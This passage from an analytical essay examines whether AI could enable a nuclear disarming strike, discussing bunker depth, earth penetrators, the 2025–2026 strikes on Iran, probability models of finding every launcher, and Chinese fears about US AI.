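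The test differed greatly from an attack on a warning network. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders were trying to stop the models, and a setup error gave them more access at the start than the testers intended. Military warning networks may have no connection to the public internet, so an intruder would have to find a way in before it could search for weaknesses. Isolation can fail because people still have to maintain and update the equipment, but it removes the easy starting point that the test provided.

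Redundancy makes the attacker's task even harder. Winter-Levy expects states to use several networks with different software and frequencies, and some non-digital equipment. Twelve successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78 per cent. An attacker with that chance against each of five independent networks would defeat all five only 29 per cent of the time. With a 95 per cent chance against each, it would do so 77 per cent of the time. A weakness shared by all five would make the attack much easier, so the variety of the networks matters as much as their number.

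An attacker would also struggle to estimate its chances of success. It could not safely test the attack on the real network, because defenders who discovered the test might mistake it for the start of a nuclear strike. It would have to test on a copy, and a copy built from incomplete intelligence could lack the component that would make the real attack fail. While the attacker waited to use its access, defenders might discover the intrusion and repair the weakness or watch what the intruder did.

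Defenders can use the same AI to look for weaknesses first, and they have the real designs to work from. But old military systems can be slow to repair, and operators cannot simply switch off a warning network to install a change. How quickly the defender can fix the weaknesses its own model finds may therefore matter more than which side has the better model.

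## Why would deep bunkers survive even when their location is known?

Early warning is useful only if someone survives to act on it, so governments put some command posts deep inside mountains. These posts are hard to keep secret because they take years to dig, but the rock protects them because it can keep even a well-aimed warhead hundreds of metres away.

### How rock weakens an explosion

A nuclear explosion at or just below ground level sends a shock, a wave of very high pressure, through the rock. If the shock is still strong when it reaches a tunnel, it can crush the walls or throw slabs of rock off them. It weakens as it travels, mainly because it spreads over a growing area. It also loses energy cracking and deforming the rock, and faults and boundaries between layers scatter some of the rest.

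The greatest depth at which a weapon does a given amount of damage is roughly proportional to the cube root of its yield, or explosive energy, because the energy spreads through a volume of rock, and volume grows with the cube of distance. By this simple estimate, called cube-root scaling, a weapon needs eight times the yield to do the same damage twice as deep.

Concrete and steel help a structure withstand more pressure, but only up to the strength of the material. A close enough explosion will also dig a crater that destroys a shallow structure. Depth reduces the pressure that reaches the structure and keeps a minimum distance between it and the explosion, even if the warhead is perfectly aimed.

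Suppose an attacker's typical miss distance falls from 200 metres to 50. For a target at the surface, the explosion is four times closer, which under cube-root scaling is like using a warhead 64 times as powerful. For a bunker 700 metres down, the distance to the explosion falls only from 728 to 702 metres, which is like adding 12 per cent to the yield.

### What can penetrating weapons reach?

An earth penetrator is a bomb or warhead built to burrow into the ground before it explodes. Congress asked for a study of nuclear versions, and the resulting report, the National Research Council's *Effects of Nuclear Earth-Penetrator and Other Weapons* (2005), is still a standard public reference. The study committee also read classified reports and wrote a secret annex, but said the annex did not change any of its conclusions.

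The US Defense Department estimated at the time that potential adversaries had about 10,000 hardened or deeply buried facilities, and that a fifth of them had a major strategic function. Many underground command complexes and missile tunnels were 100 to 400 metres deep, most of them less than 250. A few were 500 or even 700 metres deep, in strong granite or limestone.

A penetrator that explodes a few metres underground puts far more of its energy into the rock than a weapon that explodes on the surface. The committee calculated that it therefore needs 15 to 25 times less yield to destroy the same buried target. Most of that gain comes in the first three metres, so going deeper adds fairly little. Penetrators also can't go very deep. One that could get 100 metres into silty clay would stop after about 12 metres in medium-strength rock.

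The committee estimated that a 300-kiloton penetrator could destroy a buried target with high probability down to about 200 metres, and a 1-megaton one down to about 300 metres. These figures fit a rule that depth grows with the cube root of yield, since 3.3 times the yield should reach about 1.5 times as deep. By that rule, destroying a target at 700 metres would take about 13 megatons. This is a rough extrapolation well beyond the depths the committee gave, but 13 megatons is far more than the yield of any weapon publicly known to be in service.

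A better penetrator would not remove that margin. If engineers, perhaps with AI's help, built one that could penetrate 100 metres of hard rock, it would still be 600 metres from the deepest bunkers and would need a yield of about 8 megatons to destroy them.

By the same figures, shallower bunkers are much more vulnerable. A 1-megaton penetrator could reach most of the command complexes that the committee described. The confidence Winter-Levy expressed to 80,000 Hours about bunkers 700 metres down therefore applies to only a small minority of underground command posts.

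Planning such an attack also involves a lot of guesswork. The calculations assume that the attacker knows the bunker's layout and that the weapon works, but the National Research Council considered perfect intelligence unlikely for the vast majority of targets. Evidence on how tunnels fail came from only eight underground nuclear tests, only two of which were designed to test structures in granite. Estimates of the pressure at a given depth could be wrong by a factor of two or more. AI might improve the simulations, but it cannot supply the missing data on faults and layers inside a mountain that the attacker has never been able to drill.

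A nuclear attack on a deep bunker would also produce fallout. A 300-kiloton explosion would have to be about 800 metres down to keep its radioactive gases underground, far deeper than any penetrator can go. The committee estimated that deaths and injuries would range from hundreds in remote areas to more than a million in cities. *Many Deaths Still Expected With Earth-Penetrating Nuclear Weapons* (2005) gives the same warning about populated areas. The risk of such casualties might stop a government from using one nuclear weapon against one bunker, but it would matter less to an attacker already firing hundreds of warheads in a disarming strike.

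### Silos are hard but shallow

A missile silo must open at the surface to launch its missile, so it has no rock overhead to keep an accurate warhead at a distance.

Lieber and Press argue that large gains in accuracy have made hardening less effective. For example, a submarine warhead's chance of destroying a silo has risen from about 9 to about 90 per cent. In a simple model where misses scatter randomly around the target, that increase would require a warhead to land about five times closer at the same yield, or to be more than 100 times as powerful at the same accuracy.

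AI had little to do with this change. The Belfer Center brief attributes it to better missile guidance and more precise submarine navigation. Two warheads per silo would already destroy nearly all the silos, so AI could add little, though it might help an attacker save warheads by identifying which silos are empty.

In their 2018 letter to the American Physical Society, MacDonald and Carr accepted the technical point but thought its strategic importance was limited, because only the United States and Russia then kept a significant share of their weapons in silos and both had known about the danger for decades. China's new silos have made the first reason out of date. The second is still sound, because all three countries also have submarines and other forces that do not depend on silos.

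Lieber and Press's argument is much weaker for deep bunkers. Once an attacker can land a warhead exactly on top of a bunker, further improvements in accuracy don't help.

### What happened to Iran's buried sites?

The best recent evidence on attacks against buried targets comes from Iran. On 22 June 2025 the United States bombed nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Fordow was the hardest target. Its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, stood in halls reportedly 80 to 90 metres inside a mountain.

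The heaviest American conventional bomb, the GBU-57, weighs 30,000 pounds (13.6 tonnes) and reportedly penetrates about 60 metres. At Iran's Fordow site, the bombs did not have to get through all the rock, because they reached the underground complex through existing openings, said General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff (Lerner, 2026, *Why Last Year's Bunker-Buster Success May Not Be Repeated At Pickaxe*). The attack also drew on more than 15 years of study, including by two Defense Department specialists who had watched Iran dig the site. To the extent that the attack succeeded, it did so because the US knew this one site in detail, and most of that knowledge was gathered before today's AI existed.

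American officials disagreed about the results, as Croucher (2026) recounts in *Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt*. President Trump called the sites "completely and totally obliterated". Three days later, a leaked assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency put the setback to Iran's programme at a few months. Hegseth, the defence secretary, said it was years, and in early July the Pentagon's spokesman estimated one to two years.

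Some of this disagreement may have been about how much uranium and how many centrifuges survived elsewhere, which also affect how long a programme is delayed. Two analysts could therefore agree about the damage at Fordow and still give very different estimates of the delay.

American and Israeli forces damaged Iran's nuclear facilities again in the war that began in February 2026, when they also blocked the entrances to many of its missile tunnels. In October Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), said the agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild any site damaged in 2025 or 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear facilities damaged in US strikes* (2026). But since the June 2025 bombing, the agency had been unable to verify Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short step from weapons grade.

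Inspectors also have not found one of the plants. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and the agency planned to inspect it on 13 June, the day the bombing began. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats have said they believe it is in a tunnel network that the attackers bombed.

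Iran has kept building at Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz. Neither campaign struck it, according to Cook (2026), in *What a US nuclear strike on Iran's Pickaxe Mountain could look like*. It is an estimated 80 to 145 metres deep and would be hard to destroy even with the largest conventional bombs. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, a summary of a September 2026 study, reports that the site did not appear to be operating yet. The United States and Israel believe that Iran has moved thousands of centrifuges there. In late November, Trump named it as a target if the United States attacks again, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pickaxe Mountain will be target if US strikes Iran again*.

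### How much do these strikes say about a nuclear attack?

To destroy a bunker, a conventional bomb has to explode inside it or very close to it. A 300-kiloton nuclear warhead would release about 22,000 times as much energy as a GBU-57, even if the GBU-57's whole weight were explosive, and that is enough to crush tunnels from the surface. Pickaxe Mountain's depth therefore protects it well against conventional bombs but poorly against large nuclear ones.

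Other differences favour the defender. In Iran the attackers controlled the air and could come back, but an attacker could not count on either in a disarming strike against Russia or China. Analysts at RUSI warned that collapsing a site's entrances would only buy time, and Croucher notes that Iran could start digging again almost at once. An enrichment plant has to run for months to be useful, so blocking its entrances for a few weeks does real harm. But a command bunker may need to work for only an hour after the attack, and its staff can send an order while trapped inside.

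Damage is hard to judge after either kind of attack. More than a year after the June 2025 strikes, outsiders still disagreed about what they had achieved, despite satellite imagery. In a disarming strike, the attacker would have only minutes to judge the damage, and no image from above would show whether a chamber hundreds of metres down was intact.

### Could an attacker cut off a bunker instead of destroying it?

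The strongest objection to relying on deep bunkers is that rock protects the people inside but not their communications. Antennas have to be at or near the surface, and cables have to leave the rock somewhere. The National Research Council acknowledged that an attacker might disable a buried facility, or the network it belongs to, without physically destroying it. A president could survive 700 metres underground and still be unable to order retaliation because no message could reach a submarine, launcher or aircraft.

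AI is more relevant to this kind of attack because the attack again depends on search rather than explosive force. Digging leaves a lot of evidence. A tunnel 6 metres wide and 8 metres high produces about 4,800 cubic metres of rock for every 100 metres of length, and the rock takes up more room once broken. Analysts at the James Martin Centre for Nonproliferation Studies used the size of the heaps of excavated rock, along with other satellite data, to estimate Pickaxe Mountain's depth at 80 to 100 metres, according to UNB's *Pickaxe Mountain*. CSIS compared images taken three months apart and found a new security wall around the site.

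Software could make comparisons like these every week for thousands of sites. It might detect new roads, power lines or trenches, and link a bunker to a distant antenna built at the same time. Patterns in communications could suggest which sites exchange messages, even if the attacker could not read them. Old images would be especially useful because a cable trench that is invisible today may have been obvious when workers dug it.

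Such analysis would still leave large gaps. After six years of watching Pickaxe Mountain, CSIS could neither confirm nor rule out that the site held centrifuges. Defenders can also respond to what they think an attacker has seen. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Update on Iran's Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant* describes Iran covering the entrances to an older tunnel complex with thick concrete and then soil. A state could build unneeded entrances and antennas, or dig more tunnels than it uses.

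The main defence is duplication. Suppose a bunker has ten separate links to the outside, and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. If the results are independent, the attacker has a 35 per cent chance of cutting all ten. The table shows how much this chance depends on the attacker's success rate and the number of bunkers.

| Chance of cutting each link | One bunker with ten links | Five bunkers with ten links each |
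|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | Under 1% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

Better search could therefore seriously threaten a state with one bunker and a handful of links. Having five bunkers helps a lot if the attacker is right nine times out of ten, but much less if it is right 99 times out of 100. These figures also assume that the links share no weak point. If all ten cables ran through the same building, one warhead could cut them all.

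Extra bunkers are useful only if each has someone inside with the authority to order a response, and leaders may not have time to reach one. Command posts on vehicles and aircraft can take over, but they also have weaknesses.

The length of the isolation also matters. A bunker that loses contact for three hours could not order silo missiles to launch before enemy warheads arrived, but submarines at sea could wait hours or days while staff set up a spare antenna or a relay vehicle reached the site. A state can keep these reserve links silent in peacetime so that an attacker has no transmissions to study, but unused links are also the most likely to fail when needed.

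## How close could an attacker come to finding every target at once?

A disarming strike has to succeed against launchers, submarines, silos and command posts at almost the same moment. An attacker very likely to destroy any single target could still have little chance of destroying them all, because the small chances of missing each one add up.

Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each. If the results are independent, so that missing one launcher makes missing another no more likely, the chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. At 95 per cent per launcher, the chance of destroying them all falls to about 0.6 per cent, and five launchers survive on average. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker needs about a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each.

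These percentages have to cover every step from detection to explosion. An attacker who succeeded 99 per cent of the time at each of detecting, identifying, tracking and hitting a launcher would destroy any one launcher about 96 per cent of the time, but all 100 only about 2 per cent of the time. A force of 100 is realistic, since China had 124 mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles in early 2025, according to *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2025* (2025).

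Suppose the attacker must also destroy 300 silos and five submarines on patrol. It fires two warheads at each silo, each with a 90 per cent chance of success, and has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each submarine, which is a generous assumption.

| Part of the force | Number | Chance of destroying each | Chance of destroying all | Average survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile launchers | 100 | 99% | 37% | 1 |
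| Silos | 300 | 99% | 5% | 3 |
| Submarines at sea | 5 | 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| Whole force | 405 | | 1% | 4.5 |

A third warhead for each silo would raise the chance of complete success from 1 to about 16 per cent, but would use 300 more warheads. The submarines matter most for the damage the attacker would suffer. If each submarine carried 64 warheads and each launcher and silo carried one, the average of half a submarine that survived would carry 32 warheads, compared with four on the surviving launchers and silos.

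American planners faced similar numbers during the Cold War. Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, writes in the essay *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that a secret US government study in 1983 indicated that, on generous assumptions, the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. If the chance of destroying each silo had been 99 per cent, about 14 would have survived.

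### Shared errors and shared breakthroughs

In practice, the results of searching for each launcher would not be independent. Launchers of one model look alike, their crews follow the same manual, and an attacker would probably use the same software to search for all of them. An attacker who makes a mistake about one launcher is therefore likely to repeat it with many others.

In each case below, the attacker destroys about 95 per cent of 100 launchers on average.

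| How failures occur | Chance of destroying all 100 | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.6% | Nearly always between 1 and 10 |
| 99.9% success per launcher, but a one in ten chance of an error that cuts this to 50% | 81% | Usually none, but about 50 if the error occurs |
| Everything works or nothing does | 95% | None or 100 |

The shared error in the middle row might be a kind of camouflage that is new to the attacker's software. With the same average success, shared failures make a perfect strike much more likely, but they also make possible a disastrous one that leaves 50 survivors, which an attacker who assumed independent failures would never expect.

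A single breakthrough can also help the attacker find every launcher, because software that learns to tell a launcher from a lorry can be used across the whole country on the same day. If that raised the attacker's chance of destroying each launcher from 95 to 99.9 per cent, its chance of destroying all 100 would rise from 0.6 to 90 per cent. A defender can limit this danger by using several kinds of launcher and several ways of hiding them. Submarines also help, because software that tells launchers from lorries is useless for finding submarines.

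### Why spreading out helps

Suppose 100 launchers shelter in 20 well-hidden tunnels, five in each, and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each tunnel and everything in it. The attacker then has about a 36 per cent chance of destroying the whole force. If the launchers instead move to 100 separate and slightly worse hiding places, where the attacker has a 97 per cent chance against each, the chance of destroying them all falls to about 5 per cent. Each launcher is easier to find and destroy, but the attacker now has to succeed 100 times instead of 20.

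In this example, dispersal reduces the average number of surviving launchers from five in the tunnels to three in the open. Dispersal is still the better choice for a state that thinks one surviving weapon is enough to deter an attack, but a state that wants to threaten heavy retaliation might prefer the tunnels. In practice, dispersal also forces the attacker to use more warheads, which usually strengthens the case for it.

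### Why an attacker has one attempt and no rehearsal

Once the first warhead explodes, every surviving crew knows that an attack has begun. If an attacker simultaneously launched missiles with flight times of 14 and 30 minutes, the first would explode 16 minutes before the last. If it timed them to land together, it would have to launch the slower missiles first, giving the defender's satellites up to 30 minutes to detect them.

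The attacker also needs good information on every target at the same moment. Suppose satellites can see each of 100 launchers 90 per cent of the time, and whether one launcher is in view doesn't depend on the others. All 100 would be in view together for a total of about 14 minutes a year. At other times, the attacker could still fire at the last known positions of the launchers that were out of view, but they might have moved.

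The forum essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that killing leaders and cutting communications might delay retaliation for minutes or hours, giving the attacker time to hunt for the remaining weapons. But the attack on the leaders would warn everyone else, and some crews might already have orders for what to do if one happens.

Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bomber bases in June 2025 shows how much of a force can survive a surprise attack even when conditions favour the attacker. Ukraine planned it for 18 months, smuggled cheap drones close to the bases in cargo trucks, and attacked parked aircraft that had no hard shelters. Experts think it damaged or destroyed up to 70 per cent of Russia's operational strategic bombers, according to CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?*. A disarming strike that left 30 per cent of a nuclear force intact would have failed.

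An attacker can test parts of its plan by firing missiles at test ranges, tracking its own lorries, and checking whether a vehicle it followed during a foreign exercise was a launcher. But it would need about 3,000 realistic trials in a row without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the whole sequence works at least 99.9 per cent of the time. No one can run such trials against another country's alerted forces. The attacker also learns nothing from peacetime checks about launchers it has never detected, and it may not know how many of those exist.

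Planners could use AI to run millions of simulated attacks and find mistakes in timing and coordination. But the simulations would all share the same assumptions about where the enemy hides its forces and how it would react. If one of those assumptions were wrong, running more simulations would make the attacker more confident without correcting the error.

### Retaliating after the leaders are dead

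An attacker might hope to avoid most of this problem by killing the few people who can order retaliation. Britain's letters of last resort are meant to defeat such a plan. Each new prime minister writes secret instructions for the commander of every missile submarine to open if Britain is destroyed. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that a letter may tell the commander to launch or not to launch. An attacker that destroyed the government could not know which, so it would still be risking retaliation against its own cities.

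The Soviet Union's answer was Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. Published accounts differ on whether it could trigger retaliation entirely by itself or needed officers in a protected bunker to make the final decision. This matters because officers might recognise a false alarm or refuse to fire, while an automatic system would simply apply its rules to its sensor readings.

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in War on the Rocks that the United States needs a dead hand of its own. A later article there points out that automation might also make aggressive threats more believable. For example, a state that had invaded a neighbour could threaten automatic nuclear use against anyone who intervened.

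A letter or an automatic system protects the decision to retaliate, so an attacker still has to find the submarines and launchers. Neither is any use once they are destroyed.

### How many Chinese weapons would survive?

China has long accepted much more doubt about its ability to retaliate than the United States or Russia. The political scientist Wu Riqiang calls its approach "first strike uncertainty", which means never letting an enemy be confident of destroying all of China's nuclear forces. Wu adds in *Certainty of Uncertainty* that the uncertainty must be high enough to deter an attack.

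*Living with Uncertainty* (Wu, 2020) used a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to estimate what China could have fired back after a hypothetical Soviet attack in 1984 or American attack in 2000 or 2010. Wu found that China's retaliation was "far from assured" and concluded that China's standard for effective deterrence is very low. *Merits of Uncertainty*, the Belfer Center's summary of a Harvard seminar by Wu, attributes this partly to China's faith in the taboo against using nuclear weapons. China also cares more about keeping political control of its weapons than about making them hard to destroy.

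CSIS applied Wu's model to China's forces in 2025 and to a possible force in 2035. It expected no silo missiles to survive an American strike in 2025, and two or three to survive in 2035, with the new silo fields full. Very few mobile launchers would survive a strike in peacetime, when they are in their garrisons. If they were on high alert, a strike in the 2030s would leave at most 22 launchers with fewer than 30 working warheads. CSIS also thinks China's submarines are probably not survivable, though there are conflicting estimates of how noisy they are.

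These results depend heavily on whether China launches its missiles in the half-hour before the warheads land. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) judges that China is probably adopting an "early warning counterstrike" posture, a form of launch on warning. If it works, China could launch hundreds of silo-based missiles before the attack arrives. CSIS acknowledges this but doubts that China's warning system is ready, because CSIS counted only three early-warning satellites.

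An American attack on 350 silos and 124 dispersed launchers would also require 2,188 warheads, at two per silo and a dozen per launcher. The United States had deployed about 1,770 in 2024, and CSIS assumes that it would hold half of them in reserve against Russia, leaving about 885. If every launcher were in its garage and needed only two warheads, the attack would require 948, slightly more than the number available. Better tracking could in principle bring the number needed against dispersed launchers closer to 948, but only if missiles could also receive new target positions in flight.

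Thirty warheads of 425 kilotons each would devastate American cities. CSIS notes that supporters of a better American missile defence hope to stop an attack of this size, but still considers any attempt to exploit China's weakness dangerous.

### Would a large AI lead change the answer?

In *The Fallacy of Nuclear Primacy*, Blair and Chen (2006) disputed a claim that the United States could already destroy all of Russia's or China's retaliatory forces in a surprise attack. Analysts now disagree about whether AI could make such a claim true.

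Winter-Levy and Lalwani think deterrence will probably survive. They argue that an attacker has to solve several very hard problems at once, while a defender only has to leave the attacker unsure that it has solved one of them. The defender may not need comparable AI, because netting, decoys and faster driving are simple. Lalwani also cites RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that AI could improve deception enough to offset better surveillance. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) contrasts Geist's view with a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that superintelligent AI could create opportunities for a disarming strike. Lonergan thinks there is no single answer, because AI has so many military uses.

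Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is much less confident that deterrence will last. He lists six things an attacker must do: prevent launch on warning, destroy the submarines, destroy the mobile launchers, destroy the silos, stop any surviving missiles, and overcome the taboo against nuclear use. He argues that these steps have been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and that AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s.

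His argument depends on the "cost-exchange ratio", which compares what one side spends on a weapon with what the other must spend to defeat it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, an arms race favours the side building missiles. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the missile still costs $1 million, the side building interceptors has the advantage.

Pimpale supports the forecast with the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development make up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. AI might do much of that work. But if all of that work became free, the remaining costs, mostly for making and launching the products, would be 31 to 51 per cent of the original total, so costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold fall would require production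 to become three to five times cheaper as well.

AI could lower the price of bought-in parts to some extent, because that price includes engineering and paperwork. Pimpale's example is the star tracker, a device that measures which way a satellite is facing. It can cost over $100,000, although its physical components may cost only a few thousand. However, much of the difference comes from spreading the cost of design and testing over a few units. A buyer of thousands of satellites would pay much less per tracker even without AI, so AI would save less on the large programmes that a disarming strike would need.

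The ratio also depends on what the defender buys. A decoy or net costs far less than a missile, and the attacker's sensors have to overcome it wherever the defender uses it. Pimpale's proposal to detect submarines' wakes with radar satellites is weaker still. Fetter and Sankaran calculated that a slow submarine 100 metres down leaves no detectable waves at the surface.

In his longer essay, Pimpale argues that a surprise attack in peacetime would be the most feasible kind, since most launchers, bombers and submarines would be at their bases and the attacker could avoid much of the searching. Such an attack depends on the defender seeing no reason for alarm while its rival builds the necessary weapons, which in his scheme include about 100,000 interceptors in orbit to stop any missiles that survive.

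In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib are undecided about whether nuclear deterrence would survive artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. They argue that the winner of a race to build AGI will not rule the world if deterrence holds, and that everyone will be in grave danger if it does not. One reason they give that it might hold is that nuclear weapons are simple, old technology that nobody can hack directly. However, this does not protect a warhead from a nearby explosion or secure the communications that carry the order to fire.

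### What could very fast AI progress speed up?

Some researchers expect AI to improve so quickly that decades of ordinary research could take months, because AI would help design its successors. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the danger depends on how fast AI progress becomes a military advantage compared with how fast threatened states adapt. If they adapt more slowly, there may be periods when a state's forces are exposed.

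| Step | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Searching images and signals already collected | Almost all of it | Collecting what the sensors missed |
| Finding weaknesses in computer networks | Most of it | Getting into isolated systems |
| Designing satellites, drones and missiles | Calculations, drawings, software | Building and testing prototypes |
| Deploying thousands of them | Planning and factory design | Factories, materials, launches, ships |
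| Preparing an attack | Plans and simulations | Training crews and winning leaders' trust |

The steps that AI does not speed up limit how soon an attacker could have a new satellite system. Suppose the system normally takes ten years: four for design, two for testing, and four for building and launching. If AI makes design 100 times faster and changes nothing else, the programme still takes just over six years. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, and Pimpale accepts that research would eventually have to wait for experiments. To finish in two years, the attacker would also have to test, build and launch about three times faster.

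Building 5,000 small radar satellites would probably take longer than launching them. At 60 satellites per rocket, they would need 84 launches, which would take less than ten months at two a week. SpaceX needed about five years to assemble its first 5,800 working communication satellites, even with a design suited to mass production. Pimpale estimates that a state could be ready to attack two to five years after gaining a sufficient AI lead. That is therefore possible but optimistic, since the state would have to build several such systems at once.

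His date for the start of that period may be too late. He expected AI to complete multi-day tasks on its own in the early 2030s, but by December 2026 models were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The design work could speed up well before the mid-2030s, even if factories do not.

A rival would notice thousands of new satellites or undersea drones and could start building more weapons or hiding places. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* notes that even the Trump administration expects its Golden Dome missile defence to take three years, which would give a rival time to respond. The essay argues that China could use that time well because it has its own AI industry. Russia has many more warheads than China but little AI, so it might fall steadily further behind. The smaller nuclear powers would be the easiest to disarm.

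Rivals may not notice new software that analyses existing data. Winter-Levy thinks the United States could greatly improve its intelligence analysis without other states noticing. This would be most dangerous for a small country such as North Korea, which foreign sensors already monitor closely. For Russia or China, much of the necessary data does not yet exist, and collecting it would take new hardware that they could see.

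### How much certainty would a leader demand?

Views differ on how much a first strike would have to destroy. Winter-Levy says most academics hold that a strike is pointless unless it destroys nearly everything, because even 10 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would devastate the United States. The other view, which has long guided US policy, is that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Its supporters aim to reduce the harm if an attack comes, which they call damage limitation. Glaser and Fetter (2016) describe this aim as fundamentally different from deterrence.

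On the second view, the answer depends on how likely a leader thinks war is. Suppose an enemy has 300 weapons and a first strike would leave five. If the leader counts only the weapons that would land on their own country, striking first looks better whenever the chance of an all-out enemy attack is above 5 in 300, or about 1.7 per cent. But if there is a one in ten chance that a shared error leaves 150 weapons instead of five, the average number of survivors rises to 19.5 and the threshold to 6.5 per cent. A leader convinced that war was coming might therefore accept a strike that would seem absurd in calmer times.

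This calculation leaves out the people the strike would kill in the other country, perhaps tens of millions. It also treats the certain loss of several cities now as equal to a small risk of losing many more later, and few leaders would see it that way. The United States had nuclear weapons four years before the Soviet Union but did not use them to disarm its rival. Winter-Levy attributes this partly to leaders' belief that the public would not tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack and their fear of starting another war.

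A state might instead try to use its advantage without firing. Pimpale suggests that it could reveal its new capabilities and demand that its rival give in. But the rival could not test those capabilities either, and would have good reason to suspect a bluff.

Lalwani asks how a president would respond if an AI system gave locations for all of China's nuclear weapons and rated them as completely certain. The president would first have to believe that the system had identified every decoy and missed no hidden launcher. Officials could check some of its results against other intelligence, and a long record of correct results would give them some reason to trust it. But that record would come from peacetime, when China had less reason to use its best methods of hiding.

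## How do nuclear-armed states react to the fear of being found?

A government cannot test whether its launchers would survive an attack, so it must act on its beliefs about its rival's sensors and software. If it thinks the rival could find its weapons, it may take expensive or dangerous precautions even if it is wrong. The rival would struggle to correct the mistake, because proving how little it can see would reveal how its sensors work.

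A small change in how vulnerable a state thinks its weapons are can greatly change how many it wants. Suppose it wants ten weapons to survive an attack. It would want 100 if it expected the attacker to destroy 90 per cent of them, 200 at 95 per cent and 1,000 at 99 per cent. In practice the attacker might run out of warheads before the numbers got that high, but the state would still have a strong reason to build more weapons.

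| Precaution | Benefit if the fear is correct | Danger if the fear is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Build more weapons | More of them survive | Rivals build more too |
| Disperse launchers earlier | Fewer are in their garages when the attack comes | Rivals may think an attack is coming |
| Delegate authority to fire | Crews can retaliate after the leaders are dead | A crew may fire by mistake or without orders |
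| Launch on warning | Missiles leave before warheads land | A false alarm may start a war |

Paul Bracken, the American political scientist who wrote the FPRI study of the hunt for mobile missiles, thinks American weapons programs led to paranoia and dangerous nuclear practices in Moscow in the 1980s. He argues that the United States appeared to be gaining the ability to disarm the Soviet Union by combining more accurate missiles, several warheads per missile, better submarine hunting and plans for a missile shield in space. The United States never built the shield, so Soviet leaders were partly reacting to a weapon that did not exist.

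### What do Chinese researchers fear?

The best recent evidence about China comes from a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies, published on 23 November 2026. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the review. Chinese military researchers warn that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the newspaper that Beijing thinks AI makes it much harder for its missiles to survive. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security said the American lead in advanced chips adds to the worry.

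Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that the United States could cut its nuclear decision-making time from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. Their forecast does not show that American leaders have adopted such a procedure.

If the forecast came true, launchers could become easier to hit. Suppose American officials lose sight of a launcher just as they begin to deliberate. The launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour, and the missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. After a 30-minute decision, the launcher could be anywhere in an area of about 5,000 square kilometres. After a 90-second decision, the area would be about 1,400. If the missile came from a submarine and arrived in 14 minutes, the same change in decision time would shrink the area from about 2,700 to about 335 square kilometres.

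Faster decisions would help an attacker most when an opportunity appeared unexpectedly. They would help less in a planned disarming strike, because leaders would do most of their deliberating beforehand and commanders would fire using their targets' latest known positions. Faster decisions would also leave officials less time to check whether the software was right, which would endanger both countries.

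Chinese experts disagree about how serious the threat is. According to China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons*, some warn that AI-enabled cyberattacks could "paralyse" nuclear systems and that drone swarms could strike launchers, command posts and early-warning sites. Others reply that drones cannot destroy hardened silos, have less range than ballistic missiles and would struggle to search mountains and oceans. Some also doubt that anyone could deploy enough underwater drones to follow missile submarines.

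It is uncertain how much these writings reveal about policy. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* cites doubts that nuclear experts have much influence on Xi Jinping, who has concentrated power in his own hands. Military textbooks may not reflect the views of China's leaders either. But China restricts public discussion of nuclear weapons, so permission to publish an argument suggests that leaders at least tolerate it.

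Foreign readers have drawn the wrong conclusions from Chinese texts before. In 2013 a Chinese defence paper left out the country's promise never to use nuclear weapons first, and some analysts suspected that China was abandoning it. Later official papers, including those of 2019 and 2025, repeated the promise. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Some Things You Need to Know About that New York Times Article* checked the Chinese sources behind an earlier Times article that had suggested a possible "major shift" in China's nuclear doctrine, and found little evidence of one.

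The 2026 review's claim is more modest because it concerns what researchers fear, not what China will do. More than 100 studies are good evidence that the fear is common among people who write about the subject, but weaker evidence of Xi's own views. People who study a threat for a living also have some incentive to emphasise it.

### What has China done?

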